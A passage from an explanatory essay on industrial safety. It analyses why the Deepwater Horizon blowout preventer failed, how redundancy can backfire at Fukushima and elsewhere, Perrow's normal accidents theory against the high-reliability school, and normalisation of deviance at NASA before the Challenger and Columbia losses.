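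The controls had far more duplication. Two *control pods*, one blue and one yellow, sat on top of the preventer, and each contained two computers. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, a system called the *deadman* would close the blind shear ram automatically, and any one of the four computers should have been able to do this alone. Each computer had its own 9-volt battery, and the two in each pod shared a 27-volt battery for opening the valves. In each pod, the valve that closed the ram had two magnetic coils, one for each computer, and either coil could open it.

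Both pods were defective. In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The Chemical Safety Board believes these faults falsely indicated a loss of power and communications from the rig. The pod therefore kept checking the hydraulic pressure, which drained its 27-volt battery some time before 20 April. After that, the pod could not open a valve.

The yellow pod had a different wiring fault. Someone had connected the two coils of the critical valve in opposite directions, so when both computers sent current, the magnetic fields cancelled out and the valve stayed shut. But one of the pod's 9-volt batteries was failing, and it probably could not power its computer in the cold water at the seabed. The other coil then acted alone and opened the valve. If a technician had replaced that battery without fixing the wiring, the deadman would probably have failed.

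The evidence for this conclusion is indirect but good. In three tests on the recovered preventer, the yellow pod closed the ram late the first time and promptly the next two times, which is consistent with its battery dying during the first test. The Board also deliberately miswired a valve of the same type, and it stayed shut when both coils had power but opened when one lost power.

The two pods had no broken part in common, but the same weak testing left the faults in both undetected. The crew closed the blind shear ram every week, but through a low-pressure control that used a different valve from the deadman's, and no regulation required a test of the deadman. Redundancy also made the faults harder to find. Even a full test might have missed them, because the crew would have seen the ram close whether four computers were working or only one. Cameron, the manufacturer, had a factory procedure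 that tested each computer separately and would have exposed the wiring faults in both pods. Transocean also had instructions for checking a rebuilt valve with both coils powered, but the Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had done so.

### How closing the well may have bent the pipe

The crew closed the upper rubber ring, which had been heavily used, at about 9:43 p.m. on 20 April, and it leaked. The National Academy of Engineering committee calculated that in March the crew had dragged about 48 of the thick joints between lengths of drill pipe through the ring while it was closed. Less than a week before the blowout, BP asked to postpone maintenance on both rings. At about 9:47 the crew closed at least one pipe ram, which sealed the well for a few minutes but could not stop the gas already in the riser.

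According to the Chemical Safety Board, closing the pipe ram also created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the drill pipe. The pipe ran through the closed ram, so the fluid inside it was still connected to the well, and its pressure at the surface rose above 5,000 psi. Above the ram, only the weight of the fluid in the riser pressed on the outside of the pipe, and that weight was falling as gas blew the mud out.

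A pressure difference can bend a pipe because no pipe is perfectly straight. Where it curves, the wall on the outside of the curve is slightly longer than the wall on the inside, so the internal pressure acts on a larger area there and pushes harder in that direction. This bends the pipe further, which increases the push. Eventually the pipe buckles, as it would if squeezed from both ends. Engineers call this *effective compression*.

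The explosion probably cut the lines to the rig, which triggered the deadman. The blades of the blind shear ram closed on a pipe that lay partly beyond their reach. They crushed and punctured the pipe without cutting through it, and the well began to flow again.

If the Board is right, a barrier that worked disabled the next one. The Board found a similar conflict between the shear ram and the rubber ring. Had the ring sealed the well as intended, the pressure inside the preventer would probably have been too high for the shear ram to cut even a perfectly centred pipe. The Swiss cheese model doesn't obviously account for a working barrier that makes the next one fail.

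### What investigators still dispute

Investigators broadly agree that the pipe was off-centre when the shear ram closed. Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a risk-management company that examined the recovered preventer for the government, made this finding in *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011). The dents in the pipe matched the shape of the ram, which the National Academy of Engineering committee thought left little room for any other explanation.

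Investigators disagree about what bent the pipe. DNV blamed the force of the oil and gas flowing up the well, and thought the pipe had most likely been bent "from the moment the well began flowing". The Chemical Safety Board calculated that the flow alone was too weak to bend it. Another possibility is that the hoist on the burning rig lost its grip and let the upper part of the pipe, which weighed more than 150,000 pounds, press down on the preventer. The Board considered this unlikely but could not rule it out, because BP and Cameron did not supply the data it needed.

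Investigators also disagree about when the ram closed. The Board concluded that the deadman closed it on the night of the explosion, but it may instead have closed on 22 April, when an underwater robot triggered it from outside. The news release *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) overstates how new the Board's account was. It says earlier investigators assumed that the pipe had buckled days after the blowout began, but DNV had put the buckling at the start.

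The Board's account of the electrical faults is stronger than DNV's because it could use a second round of tests that came too late for DNV's report. Those tests showed that DNV had misunderstood its own equipment. When its engineers thought they were powering one coil of the valve, they were powering both, and vice versa. The Board's model of the bending is plausible, but nobody knows the exact pressures and flows in the well.

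The National Academy of Engineering committee put more weight on the ram itself. It judged that the ram's faulty design had contributed significantly to the disaster, because the ram could not cut and seal a modest 5½-inch pipe under compression. Tests before the accident had suggested that rams with two V-shaped blades needed 15 to 20 per cent less force than the type on the Deepwater Horizon. But Transocean, quoted in Dittrick (2011), *Government releases DNV's findings on Deepwater Horizon BOP*, said that the preventer "functioned as designed" and that the flow from the well had exceeded what the design allowed for. That defence is hard to reconcile with the miswired pods.

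The cause of the bend matters more for safety than for assigning blame. If the flow bent the pipe, a crew may avoid the problem by closing the well early enough. But if effective compression bent it, a crew could shut in a well successfully and unknowingly disable the shear rams, its last resort. DNV recommended that the industry study whether shear rams could cut a pipe wherever it lay in the preventer. A ram that could do this, even with the pipe under compression, would work whichever of the three explanations is correct.

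### Fukushima's flooded generators

The preventer failed through a combination of small faults, but a common cause can also be a single large event. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The operating reactors shut down and diesel generators started powering the cooling systems, as designed.

About fifty minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high swept over the site, which the owner had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. Seawater flooded most of the generators, many of which were in basements, as well as the switchboards that distributed their power and some of the backup batteries. Only one of the plant's 13 generators kept supplying electricity. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their fuel melted.

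A spare generator protects against an engine that won't start, but not against a flood if both generators are in the same basement. Two of the generators at Fukushima were in a separate building and stayed dry, but they were useless because their switchboards had flooded. The same earthquake cut the plant's grid connection and caused the tsunami that flooded its backup power equipment.

### When backups make a system less safe

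The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra backups can reduce safety in three ways.

One reason backups and safety devices fail together is that every backup adds parts and connections, and with them shared causes of failure that nobody has noticed. Sometimes the added part itself causes the accident. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The conflicts between the devices in Macondo's blowout preventer are the same type of problem.

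Sagan also argued that people check less carefully when they know someone else is checking too. Macondo is weak evidence for this. The four men monitoring the well may have relied on one another, but confusing data and other jobs under way are enough to explain why they all missed the kick. The shared belief on the rig that the cement was sound is a better-documented cause. It weakened the pressure test, the monitoring of the well and the decision to close the preventer, which a designer might have counted as three barriers.

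The third danger is that people take greater risks because they trust the backup. The evidence from Macondo is stronger here. BP and Transocean both required two barriers during various phases of the work. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the industry accepted an open blowout preventer as one of them, assuming that someone or something would close it in time. The crew could therefore remove the mud, leave only the cement in place, and still appear to have two barriers.

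The companies and the regulator had reasons to doubt that assumption. In a 2002 study for the regulator, only three of six shear rams could cut the pipe once the researchers allowed for the pressure in deep water. The sample was tiny, but the result is far from the 99 per cent reliability that a 2009 DNV study reported. DNV based its figure on how many hours preventers were out of service, which is a poor guide to how they perform in a blowout. DNV also appears to have ignored the joints in the drill pipe, which make up 5 to 8 per cent of its length and are nearly impossible for an ordinary shear ram to cut. The National Academy of Engineering committee concluded that officials and many industry leaders had "misplaced trust" in the preventer as a fail-safe device.

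### Backups that work

Sagan's argument is a case against careless redundancy more than against backups themselves. Engineers in the chemical industry already use a method, *layers of protection analysis*, that limits which barriers they may count as protection. A barrier counts only if it can be checked, can stop the accident by itself, and is independent of the other barriers and of the event that starts the accident. Fukushima's basement generators would fail this test for a large earthquake, and so would three checks by a single crew whose members share the same belief.

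The generator that survived at Fukushima shows the value of a backup that differs from the rest. It was in a separate building on higher ground, and it was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps that the tsunami destroyed. It supplied reactors 5 and 6, and neither melted down. Both had already been shut down for maintenance when the earthquake struck, which also gave the operators more time. The containment building at Three Mile Island likewise differed from the other safeguards, because it needed neither operators nor instruments.

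Making barriers different from one another also reduces the calculated risk more than adding identical ones. If designers cut the fraction of failures that share a cause from a tenth to a hundredth, the three barriers fail together about once in 10,000 demands instead of once in 1,000. No number of extra identical barriers could achieve that reduction. A 2001 study for the American regulator recommended two blind shear rams on every deepwater blowout preventer. A second ram at a different height would help when a pipe joint blocks the first, but two rams of the same design might both fail on a pipe that is bent or under compression.

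Tests reveal a shared weakness only if they resemble the emergency. Manufacturers tested shear rams at the surface, on pipe that was not under compression, and so learned little about how the rams would perform on a burning rig's well. Sometimes others in the same industry already have the missing knowledge. Effective compression was new to the blowout's investigators, but the Chemical Safety Board found that engineers elsewhere in the oil industry understood it well and allowed for it when they designed pipelines, well casing and deepwater risers.

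## Are major accidents inevitable in complex systems?

Better barriers make accidents rarer, but Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no set of barriers will prevent them altogether. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful after studying organisations that ran dangerous equipment for years with very few serious accidents. The two views differ on whether good management of such a system can only postpone a disaster or can come close to ruling one out.

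### Perrow's argument

Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article from 2001, summarised the theory he had developed in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The argument has five steps:

1. Anything in a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings.
2. Designers know this, so they add backups, alarms and other safeguards against the failures they can foresee.
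3. In a system with interactive complexity, small failures occasionally combine in a way that nobody foresaw. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.
5. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however well people run it.

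The argument that major accidents are inevitable depends mainly on the claim that nobody can foresee every combination of failures. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves and that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position from time to time. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but no designer can check every one. Perrow also pointed out that operators trained only for accidents with a single main cause.

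A system is more complex, in Perrow's sense, when its parts sit close together, share components or feed back into one another, and when operators have to rely on indirect readings. Many chemical plants use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in one can upset the other. An assembly line is *linear*, because a breakdown in the middle has no unexpected effects at the far end. A university is loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent lecturer or postpone a class, whereas a reactor is tightly coupled, because the steps to cool it must happen immediately and in the right order.

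Perrow used the two properties as the axes of a chart, which gives four groups:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Dams, power grids, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loosely coupled | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

The chart does not rank systems by how dangerous they are. A dam failure can drown thousands of people, but it is usually comprehensible, and Perrow classed it as a *component failure accident*, which is preventable. He thought these accidents were far more common than system accidents. He claimed that only system accidents are inevitable, so his claim applies mainly to the systems in the top right of the table.

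Tight coupling is often a commercial choice. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry within two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in other firms' designs. In exchange, the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the owner money.

Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems need both centralised and decentralised control, which conflict. Control must be centralised because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion and only the people at the top can see the whole system. It must also be decentralised because complexity produces odd sets of small faults that only the people beside the equipment can make sense of. Macondo shows how hard it is to have both, since the relevant knowledge was split between the rig and the shore. Perrow saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

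### Inevitable but rare

Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, though he accepted that they might be very rare. A short calculation shows how an accident can be both rare and nearly certain.

Suppose a type of installation averages one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation. A single installation has about a 1 per cent chance of an accident in ten years, and its staff could work there for a whole career without seeing one. But 400 such installations accumulate 4,000 years of operation in a decade. Each of those years has a 0.999 chance of passing safely, so the chance that all of them do is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 per cent. The industry therefore has about a 98 per cent chance of at least one accident in the decade, and would have four on average.

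This calculation does not depend on complexity or coupling. Any risk above zero makes an accident almost certain if enough installations run for long enough, so calling accidents "inevitable" is not very informative unless we know the rate. If better management cut the rate to one in 10,000, the chance of an accident during the decade would fall to 33 per cent. At one in 100,000, it would be about 4 per cent. Perrow's theory is interesting only if people cannot reduce the rate that far in complex, tightly coupled systems.

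Catastrophes are rarer than serious accidents, because it also takes bad luck for a serious accident to kill large numbers of people. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, by Perrow's figures. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as the wind and a crowded neighbourhood, never coincided. An industry can therefore have a high accident rate for decades before outsiders notice.

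### Organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of Berkeley began studying three organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. The researchers came to call them *high-reliability organisations*, meaning organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents.

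The best-documented work took place on aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how a landing aircraft hooks a cable across the deck. Sailors below deck set four engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight. A setting that is too heavy can tear the hook off the aircraft, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll into the sea. Up to a dozen people listened as the crew called out and repeated the settings. By April 1987, USS Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting.

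The researchers had expected a rigid military hierarchy but found something looser. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flying if he saw a danger, and nobody would punish him for a false alarm. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, writes that such organisations generally pass decisions down the ranks in routine work, but in an emergency let whoever knows most decide. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organisation that can switch between centralised and decentralised control does not have to choose one.

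The carriers also trained constantly. Nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months. Rochlin and colleagues thought this seemingly dangerous turnover helped, because newcomers kept questioning the routines and experienced sailors had to keep explaining them. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly increased.

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who joined the Berkeley group, later condensed such findings into five principles with Kathleen Sutcliffe. Daniel Little's essay *High reliability organizations* describes them roughly as follows:

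1. Preoccupation with failure: look for small signs that something unexpected is happening, and learn from near misses.
2. Reluctance to simplify: don't explain away an odd event by treating it as a familiar, harmless one.
3. Sensitivity to operations: keep managers in touch with the work itself.
4. Commitment to resilience: have the people and equipment to recover from something nobody planned for.
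5. Deference to expertise: let the people who understand the problem decide, whatever their rank.

The crew at Macondo broke the second principle when they accepted the "bladder effect" as the reason for the pressure in the drill pipe. But the principles are easier to apply in hindsight. Perrow's complaint about the flood of reports to the nuclear regulator applies here, since an organisation that investigated every weak signal would have little time for other work.

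### How far the carriers count against Perrow

Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability picks organisations that already seem reliable. This is a serious flaw because if unreliable organisations also train constantly and double-check their work, those practices cannot explain the difference in reliability, and studying only reliable organisations would not reveal this. Perrow's method has the opposite flaw, since he built his theory largely on accidents, even though he complained that investigators blame an accident on conditions A and B without checking the plants that had A and B but no accident.

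The Berkeley group also studied only parts of organisations. While the flight deck of the Enterprise was building its excellent record, the ship ran aground on Bishop Rock off San Diego, perhaps partly because it was in an unusually demanding exercise. Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon reactor, also owned the gas pipeline that exploded at San Bruno, California. Roberts lists that explosion among failures of reliability.

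The landing record is weaker evidence about Perrow's theory than it first appears. A crew may set the engines as many as a thousand times on a busy day, and everyone knows what a wrong setting can do, whereas a normal accident involves a combination of events that nobody has met before. The risk was also not zero. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one in a million settings. At that rate, a ship that makes 30,000 to 40,000 settings on a long deployment has about a one in thirty chance of a serious error. The Navy had made a known hazard extremely rare, which is a real achievement but is compatible with Perrow's arithmetic.

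Air traffic control is an awkward case for both sides. Rochlin and colleagues noted that controllers stay far from the limits of safety, for example by keeping aircraft five miles apart. Perrow cited the same sort of rule as proof that the system had become more loosely coupled. On his account, the controllers succeeded by moving the system out of the dangerous part of his chart. That is still good news for anyone running a hazardous system, because it means the system's place on the chart can change.

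Some safety researchers reject both theories. Dulac, Marais and Leveson, in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, call Perrow unnecessarily pessimistic, but also doubt that the high-reliability findings are much use for complex systems.

### Sagan's test

*The limits of safety* (Sagan, 1993) tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the nuclear forces had strict discipline and plenty of backups, and none of their weapons had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. If the high-reliability theorists were right, the archives should have shown few close calls and commanders who learned from them. Perrow's theory implied that the archives would reveal strange, hidden failures, some of them involving the safety devices.

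Sagan found many previously unknown close calls in formerly classified records, including incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His main case on redundancy was the crash of a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The bomber had been watching over the early-warning radar at Thule so that commanders could tell a Soviet attack from a broken communications link. If it had crashed into the base, commanders might have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, as they would have expected in an attack. A 1959 study by Sandia Laboratory, which worked on nuclear weapons, had already warned that an accident might look like the start of a war. The National Security Archive has published the study.

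Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow, and his summary of *Limits of safety* gives three reasons. Extra safety devices often created hidden ways for several systems to fail together, tight coupling spread failures from one system to another, and organisations protected their own interests instead of learning from accidents. Perrow welcomed the last point as an important addition to his theory, which had focused more on the structure of systems than on the motives of the people running them. Sagan concluded that a serious accident would occur in the long run unless the United States radically changed the way it kept its weapons.

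A close call can support either theory, because something went wrong and something else kept it from becoming a disaster. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* notes that at least some of the safety systems worked in these accidents, and that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash. Some people inside the system also learned a great deal. According to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sandia engineers such as Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray eventually persuaded the Pentagon to adopt safer weapons. But they often had to overcome resistance from senior Air Force officers and officials who feared a loss of readiness, much as Sagan would have expected.

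There has been no accidental nuclear explosion in about eighty years. This record rules out a very high annual risk, but not one that most people would find alarming. If the risk had been 2 per cent every year, the chance of eighty years without an accidental explosion would still be about one in five.

### What happened to Perrow's forecast

Perrow's one prediction with a number and a date, made in 1981, was that American reactors would have about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents in the next five years. He had counted at least sixteen before Three Mile Island. He put the total operating time at 400 plant-years, so he was forecasting one event per 25 plant-years.

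Nobody can say exactly how accurate this forecast was, because Perrow did not define a near accident. It was badly wrong if he meant sixteen more accidents like Three Mile Island, but it may well have been right if he meant sixteen events that might have become serious under other circumstances. Twenty years later, Perrow could point to several other accidents at nuclear plants that looked like system accidents, but he described them as close calls.

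American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without a meltdown. If meltdowns happened once every 500 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about one in 3,000, so the true rate was almost certainly lower. At one every 2,000 reactor-years, the chance would still be about 14 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against Perrow's 1981 suggestion that the rarity of such accidents gave the country only "another five or ten years of grace". It is much weaker evidence against his general claim that they will happen eventually.

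Reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima have had far worse accidents than Three Mile Island. But Perrow denied that Chernobyl was a system accident, the kind he had called inevitable. He said the same of Bhopal, the space shuttle Challenger and the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, the other three best-known disasters since his book appeared, and blamed all four on large, avoidable mistakes.

Rochlin and colleagues had placed Bhopal and Chernobyl among the accidents that met Perrow's criteria. The criteria are too loose if informed readers can apply them to the same accidents and get opposite answers. Perrow's chart has no scale on either axis, and in 1981 he still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as if they meant the same thing. He was also inconsistent about Fukushima. Perrow (2011) described the disaster as commonplace, even prosaic, while the abstract of his *Fukushima and the Inevitability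 of Accidents* linked it to the "normal" accidents of complex, tightly coupled systems.

This looseness makes the theory difficult to refute. Perrow wrote in 2001 that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled had since become more linear or more loosely coupled. If researchers infer from a good safety record that a system has changed in this way, and from a bad one that it has not, no record can count against the theory. They can avoid this problem by measuring complexity and coupling before they count the accidents. Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker tried this in the petroleum industry in 1999, and Perrow thought their results supported him. Their work is evidence that researchers can compare plants within one industry, but it is much harder to say whether a reactor is more complex than an aircraft carrier.

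Perrow accepted one result that went against the more pessimistic versions of his view. Many people feared that computers would fail together on 1 January 2000 because their software could not handle the date. Repairs beforehand prevented much of the trouble, and the failures that happened stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and many others had thought.

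### Was Deepwater Horizon a normal accident?

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling did not think the blowout was inevitable, because better management would almost certainly have prevented it. Yet it also wrote that separate errors had "combined to overwhelm the safeguards", which is similar to Perrow's account of accidents as the result of interacting failures.

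Poor management explains why this well blew out when others under the same rules did not. The abandonment plan changed repeatedly, and a pressure test was misread. Management is a weaker explanation for what happened inside the blowout preventer. Better maintenance would have found the miswired valve, but even a well-run crew could have closed the pipe ram, and if the Chemical Safety Board is right, that would have disabled the shear ram.

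Commentators have also called Deepwater Horizon a classic normal accident. The best evidence for this is the blowout preventer, in which a failing battery probably cancelled out a wiring fault, the sort of hidden interaction Perrow had in mind. But the crew could have prevented the blowout without understanding that interaction, because the pressure test had already revealed the leak.

The well was not even tightly coupled for most of that time, because BP could have waited for the foam test or run a cement log while heavy mud filled it. The crew removed that slack when they began replacing the mud with seawater, and mud was bursting onto the rig floor less than two hours later. Perrow gave each industry a fixed place on his chart, but in one evening the people in charge at Macondo moved their system into the dangerous corner, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled.

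Perrow wrote that the purest kind of system accident happens without production pressure, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. Macondo clearly doesn't fit that description, since seven of the nine risky decisions that the Commission listed there saved time. Three Mile Island hardly fits it either, since Perrow himself thought the people running it had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he argued that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. One could say the same of deepwater drilling, but the history of one badly run well can't prove or disprove it, because the claim is about how careful companies would have fared over many wells.

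Perrow's comments on the spill were mainly about regulation. Paradies (2010), in *Charles Perrow*, quotes an interview from that May in which Perrow argued that industries capable of large catastrophes need heavy regulation, because the pursuit of profit will otherwise push managers into unacceptable risks. In his later article, Perrow called the regulatory failure especially dramatic. Shortly before the blowout, news broke that oil industry representatives and officials of the agency overseeing them had exchanged sexual favours and drugs.

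The scandal is good evidence that some regulators were too close to the industry, but it does not connect them to any decision about the well. Perrow warned in the same article that one can find some regulatory failure after any accident, and that a charge of systematic failure needs strong evidence of incompetence or collusion. The rules required neither the negative-pressure test nor a test of the deadman, and these gaps are stronger evidence of weak regulation. Weak regulation explains how several companies could leave the same hazards uncontrolled, but not why the blowout happened at Macondo.

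Another blowout could still be likely even if this one was preventable. Perrow gave three reasons why avoidable accidents keep happening in dangerous industries: companies are under pressure to produce, investigators often have an interest in blaming the operators, and the public bears much of the cost. He described a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies than by preventing losses. It hired more financial staff, cut back its property inspectors and insured riskier buildings, and the profits more than covered the losses from the extra fires and explosions.

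## Why do experienced organisations stop noticing danger?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and concluded that NASA's engineers and managers had sincerely believed the shuttle was safe. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, writes that many of her own assumptions about the case turned out to be wrong. She called the process that misled NASA's staff the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. Hers is the best-known alternative to what sociologists call the *amoral calculator* account, in which managers see the danger and gamble because safety costs too much. Many people suspect such a gamble behind every industrial disaster. The reinsurance company in Perrow's story made a similar bargain, knowingly accepting more fires in return for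 higher profits.

### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven astronauts on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber *O-rings* sealed each joint, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rubber.

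The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, four years before the shuttle first flew. Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joints opened slightly when they should have closed. The company didn't think this mattered much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, thought it was very serious. He drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, one warning of "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to either.

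The later history comes from the Commission, Vaughan and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compared the loss of Columbia with the earlier loss of Challenger.

| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring | Left the damage out of the top-level review before the next flight |
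| December 1982 | Tests had shown that the second ring could not be relied on once the pressure reached 40 per cent of its expected maximum | Reclassified the joint as having no backup, and kept flying |
| January 1985 | After three very cold nights on the launch pad, gas damaged a primary ring and reached the second | Judged that such cold was unlikely to return |
| July 1985 | In a nozzle joint, a primary ring had failed and gas had eroded the second | Imposed a formal constraint on launches, then regularly waived it |
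| December 1985 | Erosion had been appearing on every flight since the middle of the year | Closed the problem in its tracking system |

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports O-ring erosion on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger's last flight, and on nine of the final ten.

Vaughan thought the first decision mattered most. The engineers had predicted no damage, found some, and concluded after analysis that the joint could tolerate it. From then on, they treated similar damage as expected. When the shuttle came home with slightly worse damage, that extended the range of damage they had seen the joint withstand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this range to "an elastic waistband".

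The warnings were also harder to interpret than they look in a table. Even a piece of lint could damage an O-ring, so engineers would find a plausible local cause, fix it, and see several clean flights. The erosion on every flight in 1985 also had an innocent explanation. NASA had adopted a procedure that seated the rings more reliably but made erosion more likely, so the damage seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint. A booster manager later said that erosion "was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

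Twenty-four safe flights were poor evidence that the joint was sound. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row would still have been about 38 per cent. None of them had launched in weather as cold as the forecast for 28 January.

### The night before the launch

That forecast was about 30°F. On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The call linked 34 people at three sites.

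The engineers' case was weak by NASA's usual standards. They had prepared their charts in a hurry because they wanted a decision before the ground crew began fuelling the shuttle after midnight. They set a minimum temperature of 53°F, but their charts also included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F, and showed damage from a launch at 75°F. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later said of his concern about the cold, "I had no data to quantify it." Nobody had hurried to collect such data after the cold launch of January 1985, because nobody expected weather that cold again.

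Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, pointed out that the limit would apply to every future launch. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he asked. Thiokol's managers broke off for a private discussion, but the engineers had no new evidence to offer. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. When someone at Marshall asked for further comments, nobody spoke. The engineers in Utah did not know that Marshall's senior decision-maker had been listing the people he would need to call to stop the launch.

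Engineers normally had to prove that a shuttle was safe to launch, but on the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Missing data, which would usually have stopped a launch, therefore let this one go ahead. Vaughan found no sign that anyone had set out to reverse the rule. The participants challenged the engineers hard, demanded numbers and deferred to rank, as they always did. Those habits worked well for testing a recommendation to fly but badly for testing a recommendation to wait.

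### Mistake or misconduct?

The Presidential Commission blamed the managers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission's finding that they had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to tell their superiors or act promptly. Many people took this to mean that managers had broken safety rules to protect the schedule.

Vaughan found several facts that did not fit the view that managers knowingly took the risk. The Thiokol engineers who protested that night had repeatedly recommended flying with damaged O-rings. Some of their colleagues favoured the launch, and all but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed. NASA also had a second launch window the next afternoon, when the forecast was between 40 and 50°F, so managers who secretly feared the cold could have cut the risk by waiting a few hours. The second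 window is her best argument, though 50°F was still below Thiokol's limit and managers would have had to overrule the engineers either way.

The Commission's phrase covers both the charge that managers knew they were gambling with lives and the charge that they should have known. Vaughan's evidence is good against the first but much weaker against the second. By her account, the engineers kept recommending launches because they believed the second O-ring would back up the first. But since 1982 NASA had classified the joint as having no backup. Someone should have resolved that contradiction before the next flight, but three years later nobody had done so.

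Vaughan also thought money mattered. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, which required a high launch rate. After only four flights, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", which made further development testing very hard to justify. In her account, schedule pressure influenced the engineers as well as the managers. The engineers had set their own deadline that evening so that NASA would not have to pay to drain the fuel tank if the launch was cancelled.

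### Columbia

The two accounts suggest different remedies. If bad managers caused the accident, replacing them should help. NASA replaced them, fixed the joint and tightened its rules. Vaughan warned in 1997 that these changes left many of the organisational causes untouched.

In January 2003, 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and punctured the front edge of a wing. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow for foam strikes, but the accident investigation board thought foam might have come loose on every mission. NASA treated the resulting damage as a maintenance job. After the Challenger disaster, it had introduced the term "in-family" for familiar problems, to free up attention for unfamiliar ones, and foam got less attention because it was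 classed as "in-family".

In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters on another shuttle. Managers gave the strike a lower status than earlier losses of foam from the same part of the tank. They set a deadline for fixing the problem, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing from the Department of Defense. Managers cancelled a first request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for the images. Without the pictures, the engineers could not prove that the wing was in danger. The burden of proof had again shifted from showing that the shuttle was safe to showing that it was in danger, although this time the engineers had days to argue instead of a few hours.

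NASA had grown confident over the 87 missions between the two accidents, and cost-cutting had undone many of the reforms. The agency had cut its safety staff on the assumption that contractors would take over their work, and the Board found one person holding at least three safety posts. Columbia is strong evidence against blaming Challenger on a few bad managers, because the same pattern returned under different managers. But both accidents happened at one agency, with the same kind of vehicle. The Board also used Vaughan's concept to interpret its findings, so its report is not an independent test of her theory.

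### Drift towards a limit nobody can see

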